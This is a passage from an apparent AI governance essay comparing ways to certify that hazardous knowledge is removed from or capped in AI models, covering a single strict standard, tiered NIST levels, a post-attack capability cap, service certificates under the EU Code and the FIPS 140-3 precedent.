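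Shankar and colleagues come closest to supporting one strict standard, since they set a match with a clean baseline as the minimum for hazardous knowledge. A single standard would give providers no boundaries to design around, and its protection would remain even if the weights were stolen. But it would reject the hypothetical model over an attack that its API customers can't carry out. NIST says it has four levels to allow cost-effective solutions for different data and different settings. That reasoning applies to closed models too, if the developer can keep the weights from being stolen.

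A capability cap would limit how much hazardous ability a published model may have after an attack, however the model acquired that ability. OpenAI used a version of this rule when it tested gpt-oss, and Meta uses one in its safety framework. The cap suits open weights better than a removal certificate does, because it covers a model that works out the flu answer from harmless biology as well as one that memorised it, and the auditor doesn't need a clean baseline. The regulator still has to choose an attack budget, because enough training would push almost any model over the cap. The effort needed to recover the ability would therefore remain useful evidence, even without a certificate.

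The EU Code comes closest to certifying the service. Shumailov and colleagues' finding that even exact unlearning can't control content is an argument for that approach. But a service certificate doesn't help once the weights are stolen, and it can't cover open-weight releases because there is no service to certify.

FIPS 140-3 is a precedent for keeping the two kinds of certificate separate. A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers only the module, and NIST warns that conformance is not enough to make a module secure. The organisation that operates the module must ensure that the protection it provides is adequate and accept any remaining risk. For the hypothetical 7B model, the equivalent would be a model certificate for prompting and a service certificate for the chat product, with the developer responsible for any risk that neither covers.
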